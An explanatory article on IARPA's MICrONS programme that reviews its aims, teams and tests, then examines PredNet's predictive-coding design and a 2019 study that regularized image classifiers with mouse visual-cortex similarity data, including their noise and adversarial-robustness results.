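# What the IARPA MICrONS programme gave machine learning

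## What IARPA wanted from the brain, 2014–2016

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) was a United States government research programme that ran from 2016 to 2021 on a budget of about $100 million. It is best known for its map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) paid for the map because it wanted to improve machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples.

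IARPA funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, much as DARPA does for the defence department. It briefed prospective bidders in July 2014 and published its solicitation, the formal call for proposals, on 8 January 2015. The stated purpose, in IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) Program* (2015), was to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The resulting programs were eventually to approach human proficiency at tasks such as these:

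- One-shot learning: recognising a new category after a single example. Someone who has seen one picture of a giraffe can find the other giraffes in a photo album.
- Unsupervised clustering: sorting items into groups without labels. From a heap of unmarked photographs, the program puts the dogs together and the chairs together.
- Scene parsing: breaking an image into its objects and their arrangement. A street photograph becomes a road, a parked car and a cyclist half hidden behind the car.

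Intelligence analysts often have very little data to work with. In an interview in Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, said software would have to recognise the next case from a single picture, a single cyber attack or one record of a financial crash. He also wanted the methods to work on data that no animal perceives. In the last phase each team had to demonstrate its algorithm on "abstract, non-sensory data", and IARPA (2015) listed weather balloon measurements, financial prices and radio signals as examples for bidders. When one bidder asked whether predicting the positions of moving objects would qualify, IARPA replied that making the predictions from video would miss the spirit of the exercise.

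### From cortex to algorithm

The leading image-recognition programs of the time were convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image and passes the results through further layers of filters until it produces a label such as "cat". Training adjusts the numbers in the filters over many labelled pictures so that the network's labels are correct more often. The layout is partly based on neuroscience. Neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex and the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, respond to simple features such as an edge at a particular angle, and areas further along respond to more complex ones.

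These networks were powerful but brittle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia to evaluate if computational neuroscientists are on track* gives the example of an algorithm that has trained only on red apples and cannot recognise a green apple as an apple. Classifiers can also be fooled by adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, even though a person still sees the same object.

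In *New funding opportunity*, his announcement of the solicitation, Vogelstein explained why the remedy might lie in the cortex. Brains separate signals from heavy noise and generalise from a single example to a whole class. Software did neither well, although its best networks already resembled the visual system in outline. The difference therefore presumably lay in the details of how neurons represent and transform information and the rules by which they learn. Vogelstein located these details in circuits of hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons. Neuroscientists knew a good deal about single neurons, groups of a few, and populations of hundreds of thousands or millions, but much less about circuits of this size.

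Two further premises made the plan look practical. Many theorists believed that the cortex repeats the same kinds of computation from one stage of processing to the next, so a small, well-chosen sample would contain the essentials of the whole algorithm. New instruments had also made it possible, or nearly possible, to record and map a sample of the right size. Researchers could then work out the algorithm from the circuit and implement it in software. Vogelstein told Scientific American that a theory of what the brain computes leaves programmers with millions of ways to implement it, most of them bad, and that they were guessing among them. He said measurements from a real cortex would narrow the options to a few.

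The programme's main gamble was that researchers could read an algorithm from a brain circuit, but mapping the circuit was also risky. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines*, even a trial cube with a thousandth of the final volume would exceed the largest complete wiring map of the day by orders of magnitude, and that map had taken about six years. Still, the mappers knew what a finished map would look like, while no one knew what a successful step from map to algorithm would look like. Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and one of the programme's leaders, had just run into this difficulty. He and his colleagues had tested connections between 11,000 pairs of neurons and found three general wiring rules. Those rules alone were enough to simulate the circuit fairly well, but Tolias told Quanta Magazine that what they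 "mean algorithmically" was still to be worked out.

Others outside the programme saw the same weak point. In Scientific American, David Mumford, a mathematician with no part in MICrONS, praised the data collection but was "a little more skeptical" about transferring the findings to artificial networks. *Carnegie Mellon Joins IARPA Project To Reverse-Engineer Brain Algorithms* (Spice, 2016) quotes Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, whose faculty had just won a contract, as saying that extracting the algorithms "might be the most uncertain part of this project". Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, doubted the premise about the sample. He told Quanta Magazine that the brain consists of hundreds of specialised systems, and that the trial-and-error learning in AlphaGo, the program that had recently beaten a champion at the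 board game Go, has its counterpart in the basal ganglia, which are outside the cortex.

### Two kinds of brain data

IARPA divided the work into three technical areas. The first covered experiments on living animals, theory and machine learning. The second covered imaging the anatomy of the same tissue, and the third covered reconstructing circuits from those images and building the systems to store them. The reconstructions went back to the theorists and programmers in the first area. Bidders could propose work on one area or all of them, but IARPA (2015) warned those who did not cover all three to expect to collaborate with teams working on the others.

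The machine-learning goal limited what data the teams could collect. When a bidder who studied neural information processing in zebrafish asked to take part, IARPA refused because it would fund experiments only on mammals. Anyone who wanted to collect supplementary data had to explain how the results would inform the algorithm and why they were essential to the programme.

The data came in two forms: recordings of neurons' activity and maps of their wiring. To record activity, researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows when they fire, show the animal pictures or films, and watch the glow through a microscope. This gives a measure of how strongly each neuron responded to each image. To map the wiring, they cut the same piece of brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace every fibre from slice to slice. The resulting map, called a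 connectome, shows which neurons connect to which.

Programmers can use recordings of brain activity without a connectome, and in MICrONS the recordings were ready years before the connectome. Eyewire's *2019 Neo Update* describes the cubic millimetre as still awaiting reconstruction. MICrONS Explorer's *About the MICrONS Project* dates both the formal end of the IARPA project and the public release of the data to July 2021. The full connectome can therefore hardly have shaped the algorithms the teams built during most of the programme.

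### Phases and tests

IARPA planned three phases over five years, with a test of the algorithms at the end of each phase. The table combines IARPA's schedule with Sandia's plainer descriptions of the tasks.

| Phase | Test | What the algorithm must do | Where its ideas come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first 18 months) | Similarity discrimination | Take one example of an unfamiliar object and find others of its class among thousands of images | Published neuroscience |
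| 2 | Generalization and classification | Sort images it has never seen into the classes that people would choose | The programme's experiments in Phase 1 |
| 3 | Invariant recognition | Recognise objects despite stretching, rotation or partial concealment | The programme's experiments in Phase 2, when the cubic millimetre of data was due |

The last column matters a great deal for judging MICrONS. A team could pass the Phase 1 test with an algorithm that used nothing from the programme's own experiments, because in that phase it had only the existing literature to draw on. Such a success would be evidence that older neuroscience was useful, but it would be little evidence of whether a new and very expensive set of measurements could improve a machine. Judging each result therefore requires knowing whether the designers drew on published theory, new recordings of activity or the connectome.

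IARPA had foreseen part of this problem. It intended to judge the algorithms on "neural fidelity" as well as performance, and required each team to write a journal-style report detailed enough for this assessment. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre in New Mexico, was to do part of the assessment. It was one of two outside testers, along with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A Sandia group led by the neuroscientist Brad Aimone was to examine the computational models that linked the brain data to the software, and to assess how much of the neuroscience had carried over.

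Another Sandia group would run the performance tests, using human judgement as the standard. Tim Shead, a computer scientist, designed images of computer-generated objects according to known rules of human classification, and his group would first check that people sorted them as expected. Frances Chance, who led the Sandia effort, noted that two strangers with quite different lives will group the same objects in the same way, and she wanted to know whether a brain-inspired algorithm would too. At the end of the five years, each team would also choose a hard real-world task to demonstrate its algorithm. Sandia's example was captioning photographs, which seems inconsistent with IARPA's insistence on non-sensory data.

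The first test, with one example and thousands of images, was due in the summer of 2017. Neither testing laboratory appears to have published results from it or from the later rounds, and IARPA cited no scores from these tests when it claimed success at the end of the programme. The main evidence on how well the algorithms worked is therefore the teams' research papers and other people's attempts to check them.

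### The teams and their theories

IARPA awarded six contracts to three teams. David Cox, a neuroscientist and computer scientist, led the Harvard University team, which received over $28 million according to Harvard SEAS's *New 'moonshot' effort to understand the brain brings artificial intelligence closer*. Tai Sing Lee at Carnegie Mellon led the second team's computational work, with $12 million. George Church at Harvard's Wyss Institute led that team's work on the wiring map, for which GeekWire reported a further $21 million. Tolias led the third team, which included Baylor, Princeton University and the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. The Allen Institute put its own share at $18.7 million.

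Their methods differed widely. Cox's group planned to train rats to recognise objects on a screen and record the animals' neurons as they learned. Colleagues would then slice and image the tissue. Tolias's group worked with mice and used a form of microscopy that reaches the deeper layers of the cortex. Church proposed that, instead of tracing fibres, his laboratory would tag each neuron with its own genetic barcode and chemically join the barcodes wherever two neurons met. Lee conceded that nobody had yet made this work.

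Only Tolias's team is still on IARPA's list. The agency's current page, IARPA's *MICrONS*, lists Baylor, the Allen Institute and Princeton as the prime performers. An archived version from December 2020, IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, also listed Harvard, but no longer Carnegie Mellon or the Wyss Institute. Harvard was gone by the January 2022 fact sheet, IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022). These dates show only roughly when the list changed. There seems to be no public record of when or why the algorithm work at Harvard and Carnegie Mellon stopped.

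The teams all began from one theory of vision, analysis by synthesis, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and then reconciles the prediction with what arrives from the eyes. The theory would explain why the cortex has about as many connections running back as forward, since the backward ones could carry predictions. In standard convolutional networks of the time, information ran only forward, from image to label. Each team had its own guess about the form the predictions take. Cox's team thought of the brain as a physics engine that simulates how the world should look, and Lee's thought of it as a library of parts with rules for assembling them. Tolias's team thought the predictions were statistical expectations that the brain had built up from experience.

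A programmer can turn such a theory directly into the design of a network, as Cox's group did with PredNet, a program that predicts the next frame of a video. Recordings of activity allow a different approach, which needs no theory of what the neurons are doing. It relies on regularization, a common technique for steering what a network learns. Training normally reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Regularization adds a penalty:

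total loss = error on the task + λ × penalty

The penalty grows when the network has a property its designers do not want, such as very large filter values, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. If the penalty instead measures how much the network's internal responses to a set of images differ from a brain's, training will push those responses towards the brain's while the network learns its ordinary task. Tolias's group tried this in 2019 with recordings from mouse visual cortex.

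## PredNet: a network built from a theory of the cortex, 2016–2020

In 2016, the year the MICrONS teams started work, Cox's group at Harvard released the video-prediction network PredNet (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016, *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*). They based its design on predictive coding, a theory of the cortex that was already well known in neuroscience, and trained it on ordinary video, using no MICrONS recordings. IARPA expected algorithms in Phase 1 to draw on published theory of this kind.

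The paper's acknowledgements credit IARPA contract D16PC00002, the National Science Foundation and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. They do not name MICrONS, although Cox was leading one of its teams at the time.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a specific version of analysis by synthesis, the theory all three teams started from. Predictive coding holds that each visual area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, the one nearer the eyes, and sends the prediction down through the backward connections. The lower area subtracts the prediction from the signal it receives and passes up only the difference, the prediction error. The higher area then uses the error to correct its next prediction.

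Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard helped popularise the theory in 1999, as Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) recount in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*. Rao and Ballard wanted to explain why many neurons in V1 fire strongly when a short bar at the right angle appears in their small patch of the scene, but fire less when the bar extends beyond it. This effect, called length suppression, makes sense if the neurons signal prediction errors. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the middle of a long bar is predictable from its ends and produces little error, whereas a short, isolated bar is unexpected and produces more. The effect is harder to explain if the neurons simply detect edges, because a longer edge is still an edge.

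Prediction also suits machine learning because it needs no labels. The next frame of the video is the correct answer. Lotter and colleagues argued that a network cannot predict how a scene will change without learning something about the objects in it and how they move. They hoped that what the network learned would then help it perform other tasks after training on only a few labelled examples.

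### Inside the network

PredNet is a stack of four or five layers, each with the same four parts. The table gives the rule for each part in layer l at time t. Layer 0 is the lowest and deals with the pixels.

| Part | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | A₀ᵗ = the current frame; above that, Aₗᵗ = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(Eₗ₋₁ᵗ))) | What the layer has to predict |
| Prediction (Â) | Âₗᵗ = ReLU(Conv(Rₗᵗ)) | The layer's guess at its target |
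| Error (E) | Eₗᵗ = [ReLU(Aₗᵗ − Âₗᵗ); ReLU(Âₗᵗ − Aₗᵗ)] | Where the guess was too low, and where it was too high |
| Representation (R) | Rₗᵗ = ConvLSTM(Eₗᵗ⁻¹, Rₗᵗ⁻¹, Upsample(Rₗ₊₁ᵗ)) | The layer's memory, from which it makes the guess |

Conv applies a set of learned filters, as in any convolutional network. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. MaxPool shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and Upsample enlarges the signal from the layer above so that the sizes match. ConvLSTM is a standard component with a memory, and training determines what it keeps from earlier frames.

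At each time step the network makes two passes. It first updates the representations from the top layer down, so that each layer can use the one above it. It then works from the bottom up, computing each layer's prediction and error and turning the error into the next layer's target. Every layer above layer 0 therefore receives the filtered errors of the layer below instead of the image. This is the main idea borrowed from neuroscience, and it appears in the first row of the table.

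Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network predicted 0.5. The first error unit holds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second computes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the pair is [0.3, 0]. If the network had predicted 0.8 for a pixel of 0.5, the pair would be [0, 0.3]. Lotter and colleagues compare the two kinds of unit to neurons early in the visual system, some of which respond to a bright centre with a dark surround and others to the reverse.

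Training reduces the total activity of the error units:

loss = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ / nₗ) × (sum of the error units Eₗᵗ)

Dividing by nₗ, the number of units in the layer, keeps large layers from dominating the total. The weight λₜ is zero for the first frame, because the network has nothing yet to base a prediction on, and one for every later frame. The pixel above would contribute 0.3 to the sum for layer 0.

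The weights λₗ set how much each layer's errors count in the training loss. Lotter and colleagues trained one version on the lowest layer's errors alone, which rewards only accurate pixel prediction. They trained a second version on the higher layers' errors as well, at a tenth of the lowest layer's weight.

### Tests on faces and roads

The first test used computer-generated faces rotating at a constant speed. Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on 16,000 sequences of ten frames and tested it on new faces. They also built a control network with the same general layout and training, except that its layers passed activations upwards instead of errors, and calculated the score for copying the last frame.

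In the second test, the network trained on about 41,000 frames from a camera on the roof of a car in Germany, then predicted dashboard video from Los Angeles. The scores below are mean squared errors, the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixel values, so lower is better.

| Method | Rotating faces | Car-camera video |
|---|---|---|
| PredNet, loss on lowest layer only | 0.0152 | 0.00313 |
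| PredNet, small loss on higher layers too | 0.0157 | 0.00333 |
| Control passing activations upwards | 0.0180 | 0.00367 |
| Copying the last frame | 0.125 | 0.00795 |

PredNet's error on the faces was about 16% below the control's, which is the best estimate of what the brain-inspired part added. The control used ordinary machine-learning components, and its error was already 86% below that of copying the last frame. On the road videos PredNet's advantage over the control was about 15%, and its average advantage across four other network sizes was similar. Doubling the control's filters did not reduce its error. Letting the control pass errors upward at just the lowest layer closed about half the gap, which suggests that much of PredNet's gain came from passing errors upward.

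PredNet beat another group's network on a different set of car videos but lost to a second group's network on films of people moving. Lotter and colleagues had not tuned PredNet for those films.

IARPA cared more about learning from few examples, and here the results were encouraging. Lotter and colleagues took 25 new faces, each in 56 orientations, and fitted a simple classifier to PredNet's internal responses to some of the views. However many views were used for training, from one per face upwards, it identified the faces in the remaining views more accurately than classifiers built on two other networks trained without labels. This was an easy form of one-shot learning, though, because PredNet had already trained on thousands of faces from the same software.

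In a test closer to practical use, the researchers trained PredNet to predict highway video, then added a single linear layer to estimate the angle of the steering wheel. With 1,000 labelled frames, it explained 74% of the variation in the angle, and its error was 35% lower than the control's. With 25,000 labels, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees. A convolutional network trained directly on steering with 396,000 labels had an error of about 4, but it used only one frame, while PredNet used ten.

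### How far PredNet follows the theory

In *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2020) examined whether the network does what the theory describes. They trained ten variants on a harder collection of 220,000 short clips of hand actions, with labels that distinguish actions as similar as "putting something on a table" and "pretending to put something on a table".

Predictive coding implies that errors should be smaller at higher layers, because each layer accounts for part of the signal and leaves less for the next. In PredNet, the average error grew from layer to layer. The variants also predicted best when training counted only the lowest layer's errors, whereas in the theory every layer reduces its own. Rane and colleagues concluded that PredNet behaves like two modules, with the lowest layer generating the next frame and all the layers above it acting as one deep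 network that supplies context.

Lotter and colleagues had already reported in 2016 that equal loss weights on all layers made the predictions considerably worse, and that even the small weight on the higher layers increased the error by 3% on the faces and 6% on the road videos. The version with a loss on every layer did slightly worse than the control in the steering test, but better than the lowest-layer version at identifying faces, so the choice depends on the task. But the most accurate video predictor was trained without directly penalising the higher layers' prediction errors. The 16% gain is therefore good evidence for passing errors upwards as an engineering technique, but much weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

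PredNet also had trouble predicting further ahead. To predict several frames, it has to treat its own output as the next input. When Rane and colleagues tried this, the predictions turned into copies of the last frame after two steps. PredNet relies on movement between recent frames, and its own predictions soon contain too little movement to guide the next one. The network also produces a single prediction even when several outcomes are likely, so if a thumb might go up or down, the safest prediction is a blur.

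The type of video probably explains part of this failure. Lotter and colleagues used car footage, where motion is smooth, and after they trained PredNet further on its own predictions, its error stayed well below that of copying for up to ten steps. In Rane and colleagues' experiments, the videos showed hands that start and stop, and training for longer predictions helped only marginally. Their variant with an added classifier named the right action in 28.2% of clips, compared with 11.5% for the dataset's original baseline and 51.38% for the best system of the time.

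A second MICrONS leader, Lee of the Carnegie Mellon team, criticised the design and helped to build a rival called HPNet, which sends features of the image upwards and uses the errors as corrections. *A Neurally-Inspired Hierarchical Prediction Network for Spatiotemporal Sequence Learning and Prediction* (Qiu, Huang and Lee, 2019) gave several networks 20 frames of people walking, boxing or waving and had them predict the next 20. PredNet had the largest error, 108.9, compared with 80.3 for HPNet and 86.7 for PredRNN++, whose designers did not claim to imitate the brain.

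Qiu and colleagues blamed PredNet's hierarchy of errors, which they thought left it without the increasingly abstract features that long predictions need. Their figures support this only in part, because most of HPNet's lead came from processing video in blocks of five frames. A version that worked frame by frame, as PredNet does, scored 103.4, an improvement of only 5%.

### PredNet as a model of the brain

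In their 2018 paper, Lotter and colleagues asked whether PredNet's units behave like neurons. They used the version with a loss on every layer, which is closer to the theory but predicts slightly less well. Except in some tests that required special training, the network had been trained only on the German road videos.

Neurons in the visual cortex often fire briefly when an image appears, almost stop while it stays, and fire again when it vanishes. Standard convolutional networks cannot reproduce this pattern because they process each frame separately. PredNet's error units showed it, on average, in all four layers when 25 objects appeared on a grey background and then disappeared. According to the theory, the units respond at those moments because only the appearance and disappearance are unexpected.

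Length suppression allowed a more demanding comparison, because other researchers had already tested its cause in monkeys. When they cooled V2, which according to the theory sends predictions back to V1, the suppression in V1 weakened. Lotter and colleagues did the equivalent in PredNet by setting the feedback from layer 2 to layer 1 to zero. The median drop in suppression was 16% in the error units and 33% in the target units. In the representation units it was 2%, which was not statistically significant.

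The third comparison used the flash-lag illusion. When a stationary bar flashes in line with a rotating one, people see the flashed bar trailing behind. The researchers showed PredNet a bar that turned 6° per frame, with a second bar flashing beside it. In the predicted frames, the rotating bar was on average 1.4° behind its true position, while copying the previous frame would have left it 6° behind. The network had no motion to extrapolate for the flashed bar, which appeared at an average angle of 6.8° to the rotating one, although the two were aligned in the real image.

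These results show that a network trained on prediction can produce such effects, but not that the brain produces them in the same way. Lotter and colleagues claimed only that PredNet's architecture was sufficient to explain the effects, not that it was necessary. Rao later helped to develop a network with a different predictive design that also reproduces several aspects of the flash-lag illusion.

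Another illusion, Rotating Snakes, gives a further reason for caution. It is a still pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn, and a Japanese group reported in 2018 that PredNet predicts the same rotation that people see. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, confirmed this for the group's own trained network. They then trained ten more from different random starting points on the same videos. The new networks varied widely in whether they predicted motion, and none predicted it in a greyscale version, which people also see moving. A match between one trained network and human vision can therefore be partly luck, and the flash-lag angles also appear to come from a single trained network.

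In all of this work, machine learning helped neuroscience, whereas IARPA had planned the reverse. Neuroscientists gained a working model for trying out their ideas, but no one used measurements from the comparisons to improve the network. PredNet did have some influence on engineering. Rane and colleagues called it a popular baseline for video prediction and listed later networks based on it that took in a robot's motor commands or forecast rainfall.

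Neuroscientists have also continued to use PredNet. *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* describes experiments with PredNet on how prolonged exposure to one stimulus changes the encoding of later ones. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* reports that many of PredNet's units signal which side of an edge belongs to the object in front, as some neurons in the brain do. Disabling those units worsened PredNet's predictions more than disabling the same number of other units.

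## Training an image classifier to match mouse visual cortex, 2019

Tolias's group at Baylor started from measurements of the brain, unlike PredNet's designers. For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues recorded how thousands of neurons in mouse V1 responded to photographs. They then trained image classifiers with a penalty for responding differently from those neurons, a method called neural regularization.

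Li and colleagues wanted to make the classifiers more robust, so that random noise or an adversarial perturbation would cause fewer wrong answers. Animals have to see in all kinds of conditions, and the team reasoned that a network with more brain-like responses might share some of the stability of animal vision.

IARPA funded the work under contract D16PC00003. The experiment used recordings of neural activity but no wiring data, so it did not test the value of the connectome.

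### The recordings

The mice were awake and could run on a treadmill, with their heads held still, while they viewed greyscale photographs for half a second each. In each recording session, or scan, the researchers measured about 8,000 neurons at once. They showed 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, each shrunk to 64 × 36 pixels. Of these, 5,000 appeared once and 100 appeared ten times. The main results use eight scans, which seem from their labels to come from three mice.

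The researchers showed 100 photographs ten times each to measure noise. A neuron's response to the same picture varies considerably between showings, partly because the animal moves its eyes or starts to run. The researchers could average out much of this variation over ten showings, but they had only one noisy measurement for each of the other 5,000 photographs.

### From neurons to similarities

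Li and colleagues first gave each neuron a weight according to its reliability:

w = σ / η

σ measures how much the neuron's average response differs between images, and η measures how much its response varies when the same image is repeated. If σ is 2 and η is 1, the neuron gets a weight of 2. A neuron with the same σ but an η of 4 gets a weight of only 0.5, so it has much less influence on the later steps.

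They then trained a neural predictive model, a small three-layer convolutional network that predicted how every recorded neuron would respond to an image. The network also received the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, so that it could separate the effects of movement from those of the image. The researchers replaced the measured responses with the model's predictions, which contain no random noise, and gave less weight to neurons that the model predicted poorly.

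Finally, Li and colleagues calculated the representational similarity of each pair of images, which is how alike the responses to the two images are. For each image, they took the list of weighted responses, subtracted the average response to all images, and scaled the list to a length of 1. The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of matching entries in their lists, and ranges from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones.

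Suppose there were only two neurons, and image A raised their responses above average by 3 and 4. Scaled to length 1, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If image B raised the responses by 4 and 3, its scaled vector would be (0.8, 0.6), and the similarity between the two images would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. An image that raised the first neuron's response by 4 and lowered the second's by 3 would have a similarity of 0 to image A.

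The 5,000 photographs form about 12.5 million such pairs. Li and colleagues averaged each pair's similarity over the eight scans and used the average as the classifier's target. The pattern of similarities was stable across mice and days, and it varied much less between scans than between repeated showings of one image. This stability matters because each scan covered a different set of neurons, and a target that depended on which neurons were recorded would contain little information about mouse vision in general.

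The repeated photographs were also used to check the predictive model. Similarities calculated from single showings correlated at 0.39 with those averaged over the repeats, compared with 0.73 for similarities calculated from the model's predictions.

### Training the classifier

The classifier was ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. Its task was to sort greyscale versions of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The loss had the usual regularized form, with α as the weight of the penalty:

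L = L_task + α L_similarity

L_task is the classification error. The penalty, L_similarity, compares the network's similarity for a pair of images with the mouse's:

L_similarity = (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_neural)²

If a pair has a similarity of 0.2 in the network and 0.6 in the brain, the penalty is (arctanh 0.2 − arctanh 0.6)² = (0.203 − 0.693)² ≈ 0.24. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so the same gap produces a larger penalty there. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 are also 0.4 apart, but their penalty is about 0.85.

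The main experiments used α = 20, so an average penalty of 0.24 would add 4.8 to the loss. By comparison, a network that guessed evenly among the ten classes would have a classification loss of only about 2.3. Training at that setting therefore pushed the network strongly towards matching the mouse cortex.

In each training step, the network classified a batch of CIFAR-10 images and then processed a batch of pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen. The mice never saw the CIFAR-10 images, and the similarity penalty did not use the photographs' labels. The brain data could affect classification only because both tasks used the same filters.

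V1 has no exact counterpart among a network's layers, so Li and colleagues used training to determine which layers to match to it. They calculated the similarities at five layers, from the first to the seventeenth, and combined them using trainable weights that summed to 1. In nearly every run, almost all the weight went to one layer, usually the fifth. The penalty therefore acted directly on one fairly early layer and left the later ones free to be trained for classification.

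Li and colleagues matched the network's similarities to the brain's directly. They rejected a simpler design, in which the network would predict the neurons' responses through an added linear layer, because that layer could stretch and recombine the network's features to fit the neurons while the network's own similarities stayed quite unlike the brain's. Direct matching makes this less likely.

### Results on noisy images

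Li and colleagues tested the trained classifiers on images with increasing amounts of random noise. At the highest noise level, the classifier trained to match the mouse similarities was correct about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for the classifier without regularization and 10% for guessing. It was slightly less accurate than the unregularized classifier on clean images. The results are averages over five training runs from different random starting points.

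Any extra penalty might make a network more robust, even one unrelated to brains, so the researchers trained two controls. The first used shuffled mouse similarities, which kept the same values but no longer showed which images look alike to a mouse. The second used similarities from VGG19, an older image classifier, taken from the layer that earlier research had found most like V1 in monkeys. Both controls did better on noisy images than the classifier without regularization, but not as well as the one that matched the mouse. Some of the improvement therefore didn't depend on mouse vision, but the correct mouse similarities added more.

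In a further test, the researchers used similarities from a single scan. Accuracy on noisy images rose steadily as they increased α, and the results were qualitatively the same as with eight scans. This suggests the method may not need a very large set of recordings, although the researchers ran only two or three networks at each setting.

### How much came from the predictive model?

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier using the measured responses as the target instead of the predictive model's output. It did better on noisy images than the classifier without regularization, but improved less than the one trained with the model's predictions. They attributed the smaller gain to noise in the responses to single showings of an image, and concluded that the method needs a good predictive model.

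The most robust classifier matched another convolutional network's estimate of the mouse recordings, rather than the recordings themselves. Li and colleagues believed that this predictive model had removed the noise and revealed the underlying pattern in the cortex, and the rise in correlation from 0.39 to 0.73 supports them. But the model was a small network with strong regularization, so it could reproduce only fairly simple and consistent features of an image. Matching such a limited target might make a classifier more robust even if the limits have nothing to do with the mouse.

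The VGG19 control is some evidence against this, because its similarities were also free of noise and came from an artificial network, yet they helped less. But the comparison is loose, since VGG19 is much deeper than the predictive model and learned to classify images instead of predicting neurons. A better control would have been the same three-layer network trained to predict something other than brain activity. The researchers could also have shown the mice every photograph many times and averaged the responses instead of using the predictive model, but they had repeats for only 100 images. Their experiment shows that the full gain required the predictive model, but not how much of the gain came from the mouse and how much from the model.

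### Results against adversarial perturbations

In the second test, Li and colleagues attacked the classifiers by searching for the smallest change to each of 1,000 test images that would produce a wrong answer. They tried many attack settings, because a poor search would make a classifier look stronger than it was. The score is the median size of these changes, so higher is better.

The two main measures of an attack's size were L∞ and L2. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel. An L∞ score of 0.0025 means that for half the images, the attack succeeded without changing any pixel by more than 0.0025.

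| Target of the similarity penalty | Median L∞ | Median L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities from the predictive model | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse similarities gave the best scores, with an L∞ score 36% above that of the classifier without regularization. But shuffled similarities produced more than half of the L∞ improvement (0.0005 of 0.0009) and about half of the L2 improvement. Real information about the mouse raised the L∞ score by about 13% over the shuffled control. Li and colleagues did not run the shuffled control for the classifier that used raw recordings.

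All these classifiers were still very easy to fool. Even the best of them failed on half the images after pixel changes smaller than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale (about 0.0039 if brightness runs from 0 to 1). Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, had already produced a classifier with an L∞ score of 0.029, more than eight times as high as the best of these. This gap bears on IARPA's later claim that the programme had beaten the state of the art.

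Li and colleagues acknowledged the gap but pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. A network trained against L∞ attacks does much worse when the size of the change is measured in other ways, while neural regularization was not aimed at any particular attack. They also suggested that the two methods might work better together, but did not test this.

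The first point is fair, though their own method roughly doubled training time, to about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting what it took to make the recordings. The second has less support. They cited earlier work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to show that adversarial training protects so narrowly, and did not report L2 results for an adversarially trained classifier beside their own.

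They tested newer versions of their classifiers with seven kinds of attack and two more measures of how much an attack changes an image. Training with the mouse similarities again gave the best results on most measures. They write in the text that the attacks worked equally well on all the classifiers when measured by L0, the number of pixels changed, but a caption lists L0 among the improvements.

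### The reviewers' objections

The team submitted the paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In reviews that NeurIPS published under the title *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019), the three reviewers praised the idea as new and interesting, and one particularly liked the shuffled control. The reviewers also raised several objections, and the final paper addresses some better than others.

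One reviewer asked why the team had chosen mice, which the reviewer understood to be "pretty much blind". Li and colleagues replied in the final version that genetic tools let researchers record from thousands of mouse neurons at once. They accepted that mice have less sophisticated vision than primates, but said sight is still one of a mouse's major senses. They expected recordings from visual areas beyond V1 to help more. Another reviewer asked why the pictures were greyscale, and they answered that mice are not sensitive to the colours that matter to people.

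A second reviewer noted that the submitted paper tested only one network on one set of images. The researchers added an experiment with ResNet34, a deeper network of the same family, on greyscale CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Regularizing with the mouse similarities again worked better on noisy images than using shuffled similarities or no regularization. This makes it less likely that the first result was luck, but the added experiment covered only random noise, and CIFAR-100 images are as small as those in CIFAR-10. It is still unclear whether the method would help a large network on full-sized colour photographs.

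The same reviewer suspected that the predictive model had learned from only 100 images and might therefore be poor. The model had actually trained on the 5,000 photographs that were each shown once, and the reviewer later thanked the researchers for clearing this up.

Two reviewers doubted that the method was practical, because anyone who wanted new data would have to record from animals, build a predictive model and then train the classifier on both tasks. One asked whether more recordings would improve the results. The final paper gives the computing time but doesn't estimate the cost of the recordings. It also has no experiment that varies only the amount of brain data.

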